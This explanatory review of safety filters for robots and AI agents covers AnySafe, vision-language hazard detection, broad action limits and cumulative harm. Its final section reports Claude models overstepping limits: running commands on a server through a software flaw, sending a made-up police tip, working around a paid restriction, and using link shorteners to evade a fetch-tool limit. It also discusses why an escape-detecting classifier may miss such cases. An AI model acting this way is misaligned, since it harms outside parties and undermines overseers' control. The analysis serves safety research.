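Once somebody notices a new harm, they can label examples of it and retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster method for latent safety filters, in which the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid. The encoder turns this image into a latent, and another network, the projector, transforms latents so that their similarity better reflects what the user cares about. The safety margin shrinks as the robot's situation becomes more similar to the image.

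During training, the program picks images at random from the world model's data and treats each one as the forbidden outcome, so a single filter learns to avoid many different outcomes. Conformal calibration sets how similar a state must be to the image to count as a failure. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but the researchers also apply the threshold to the learned safety value and assume the value's errors are small.

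In tests on a simulated car with 50 different constraint images, the adaptable filter missed about 8% of unsafe states and refused about 3% of safe ones. These rates assume that "safe" is the positive class in the reported figures, as the class proportions imply. A filter trained for one fixed region missed about 4% and also refused about 3%. Without the projector, the adaptable filter missed 48%, so the world model's own latents were a poor measure of similarity.

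AnySafe was tested on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table. Each image showed objects in a region that the arm had to keep clear. When that region lay between two regions that fixed filters already covered, AnySafe detected the danger that the fixed filters missed. In replays of 30 recorded sweeps, AnySafe almost always kept the objects at the required distance.

AnySafe can shorten the time between noticing a harm and blocking it, but the user must still know about the harm and have an image of it. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the world model has seen the image in training. In both tests, the projector learned similarity from the positions of the car or the objects. A projector trained this way would probably compare a photograph of a contaminated bowl with other scenes by the bowl's position rather than its contents.

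### Asking a model whether something is dangerous

Language models and vision-language models learn about many harms, such as peanut allergies, from general text and images, so they could recognise a danger missing from a robot's label set.

Results so far are poor. The most accurate of the 11 vision-language models that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed 44% of failures. In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, GPT-5 missed few hazards, but only because it rejected nearly every action.

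Even these tests posed an easier problem than finding a harm nobody had listed. Tabbara and colleagues' prompt listed the objects the robot must not disturb, and the driving test had one obvious kind of failure, a collision. A test of unlisted harms would have to leave the harm out of the prompt and include many scenes that are strange but harmless.

The model also needs the relevant facts. No model can tell from an image of a scoop and a bowl that the guest has an allergy. If it also receives the guest's dietary requirements and a record of what the scoop has touched, it has a reasonable chance of recognising the danger. But a designer who doesn't anticipate the harm may not know to supply either.

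### Limits that need no list of harms

A designer can restrict an agent's effects instead of listing harms, for example by forbidding it to do anything irreversible or to spend more than $50. The ban on irreversible actions could stop the agent from sending a false report to the police even if nobody had thought of false reports, because the agent cannot reliably withdraw a report it has submitted.

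Many ordinary actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would block them. The designer then has to add exceptions, and will probably choose them with familiar harms in mind. Broad limits also miss harms with small or invisible effects. Reading private data changes nothing in the database, and a trace of peanut in a bowl is a tiny physical change.

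The system could instead hold unfamiliar plans for a person to review. If an agent proposes 5,000 plans a day, 2% of them are unfamiliar and each review takes a minute, the reviewer needs 100 minutes a day. A person can recognise far more kinds of harm than a classifier trained on spills. But the system would not send the peanut plan for review, because filling a bowl is routine. Even if it did, the reviewer would have no reason to ask about the scoop if the plan said only "fill the guest's bowl". The study of intervention timing also found that reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous.

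### Harm that builds up

Some harms come from many actions that are each acceptable. Suppose a filter lets an agent transfer up to $50 at a time, and the agent makes 200 transfers of $40. The filter passes all of them and the account loses $8,000. A lower limit would only make the transfers smaller and more frequent.

A filter can prevent this if its state includes the running total. With a total limit of $500, the filter would block the 13th transfer because it would bring the total to $520. But the designer has to know which total to track, and a learned latent may not contain it. Mootz and colleagues cite a finding that an encoder trained to predict the next latent can minimise its training loss while discarding every unstable mode of the system. An unstable mode is a part of the motion that grows if nothing corrects it, so the encoder can discard information the filter needs to predict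 a slow failure.

Harm to people can also build up over a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac point to chatbot dialogue that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm, and to irreparable financial losses from poor investment recommendations. In their model of human–AI interaction, the state includes the person's beliefs and intentions, which change with each exchange. A filter could then look for replies that gradually lead towards harm even if each one seems harmless. But the AI can't observe the person's beliefs, so it has to estimate them.

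### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

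Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude sent a made-up tip to a police department, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect a model aggressively probing or escaping its testing environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

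These categories don't fit most of the behaviour in the October report. In some of the tests reviewed, Anthropic had given Claude internet access so that it could attempt real-world tasks. A model that submits a false tip in such a test has neither escaped nor gained unexpected access. Running commands on somebody else's server is closer to what the classifier looks for, but that server was outside the testing environment. The link-shortening case also shows why a filter may need to consider several actions together, since shortening a link and opening one are each ordinary on their own.

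None of this shows that the classifier failed at its own task. Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July 2026, and some may predate the classifier. According to Rijo, the reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had already reported, and found none. They then widened the search to less severe cases where a model had interacted with real systems in unintended ways.

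Training had not prevented the behaviour either. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This broad limit does not require a list of harms, but it rules out tests that need the live web. The company says the new tools blocked every case in its report. Because it had already found those cases, the result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a fifth kind. The report also omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the behaviour occurred.
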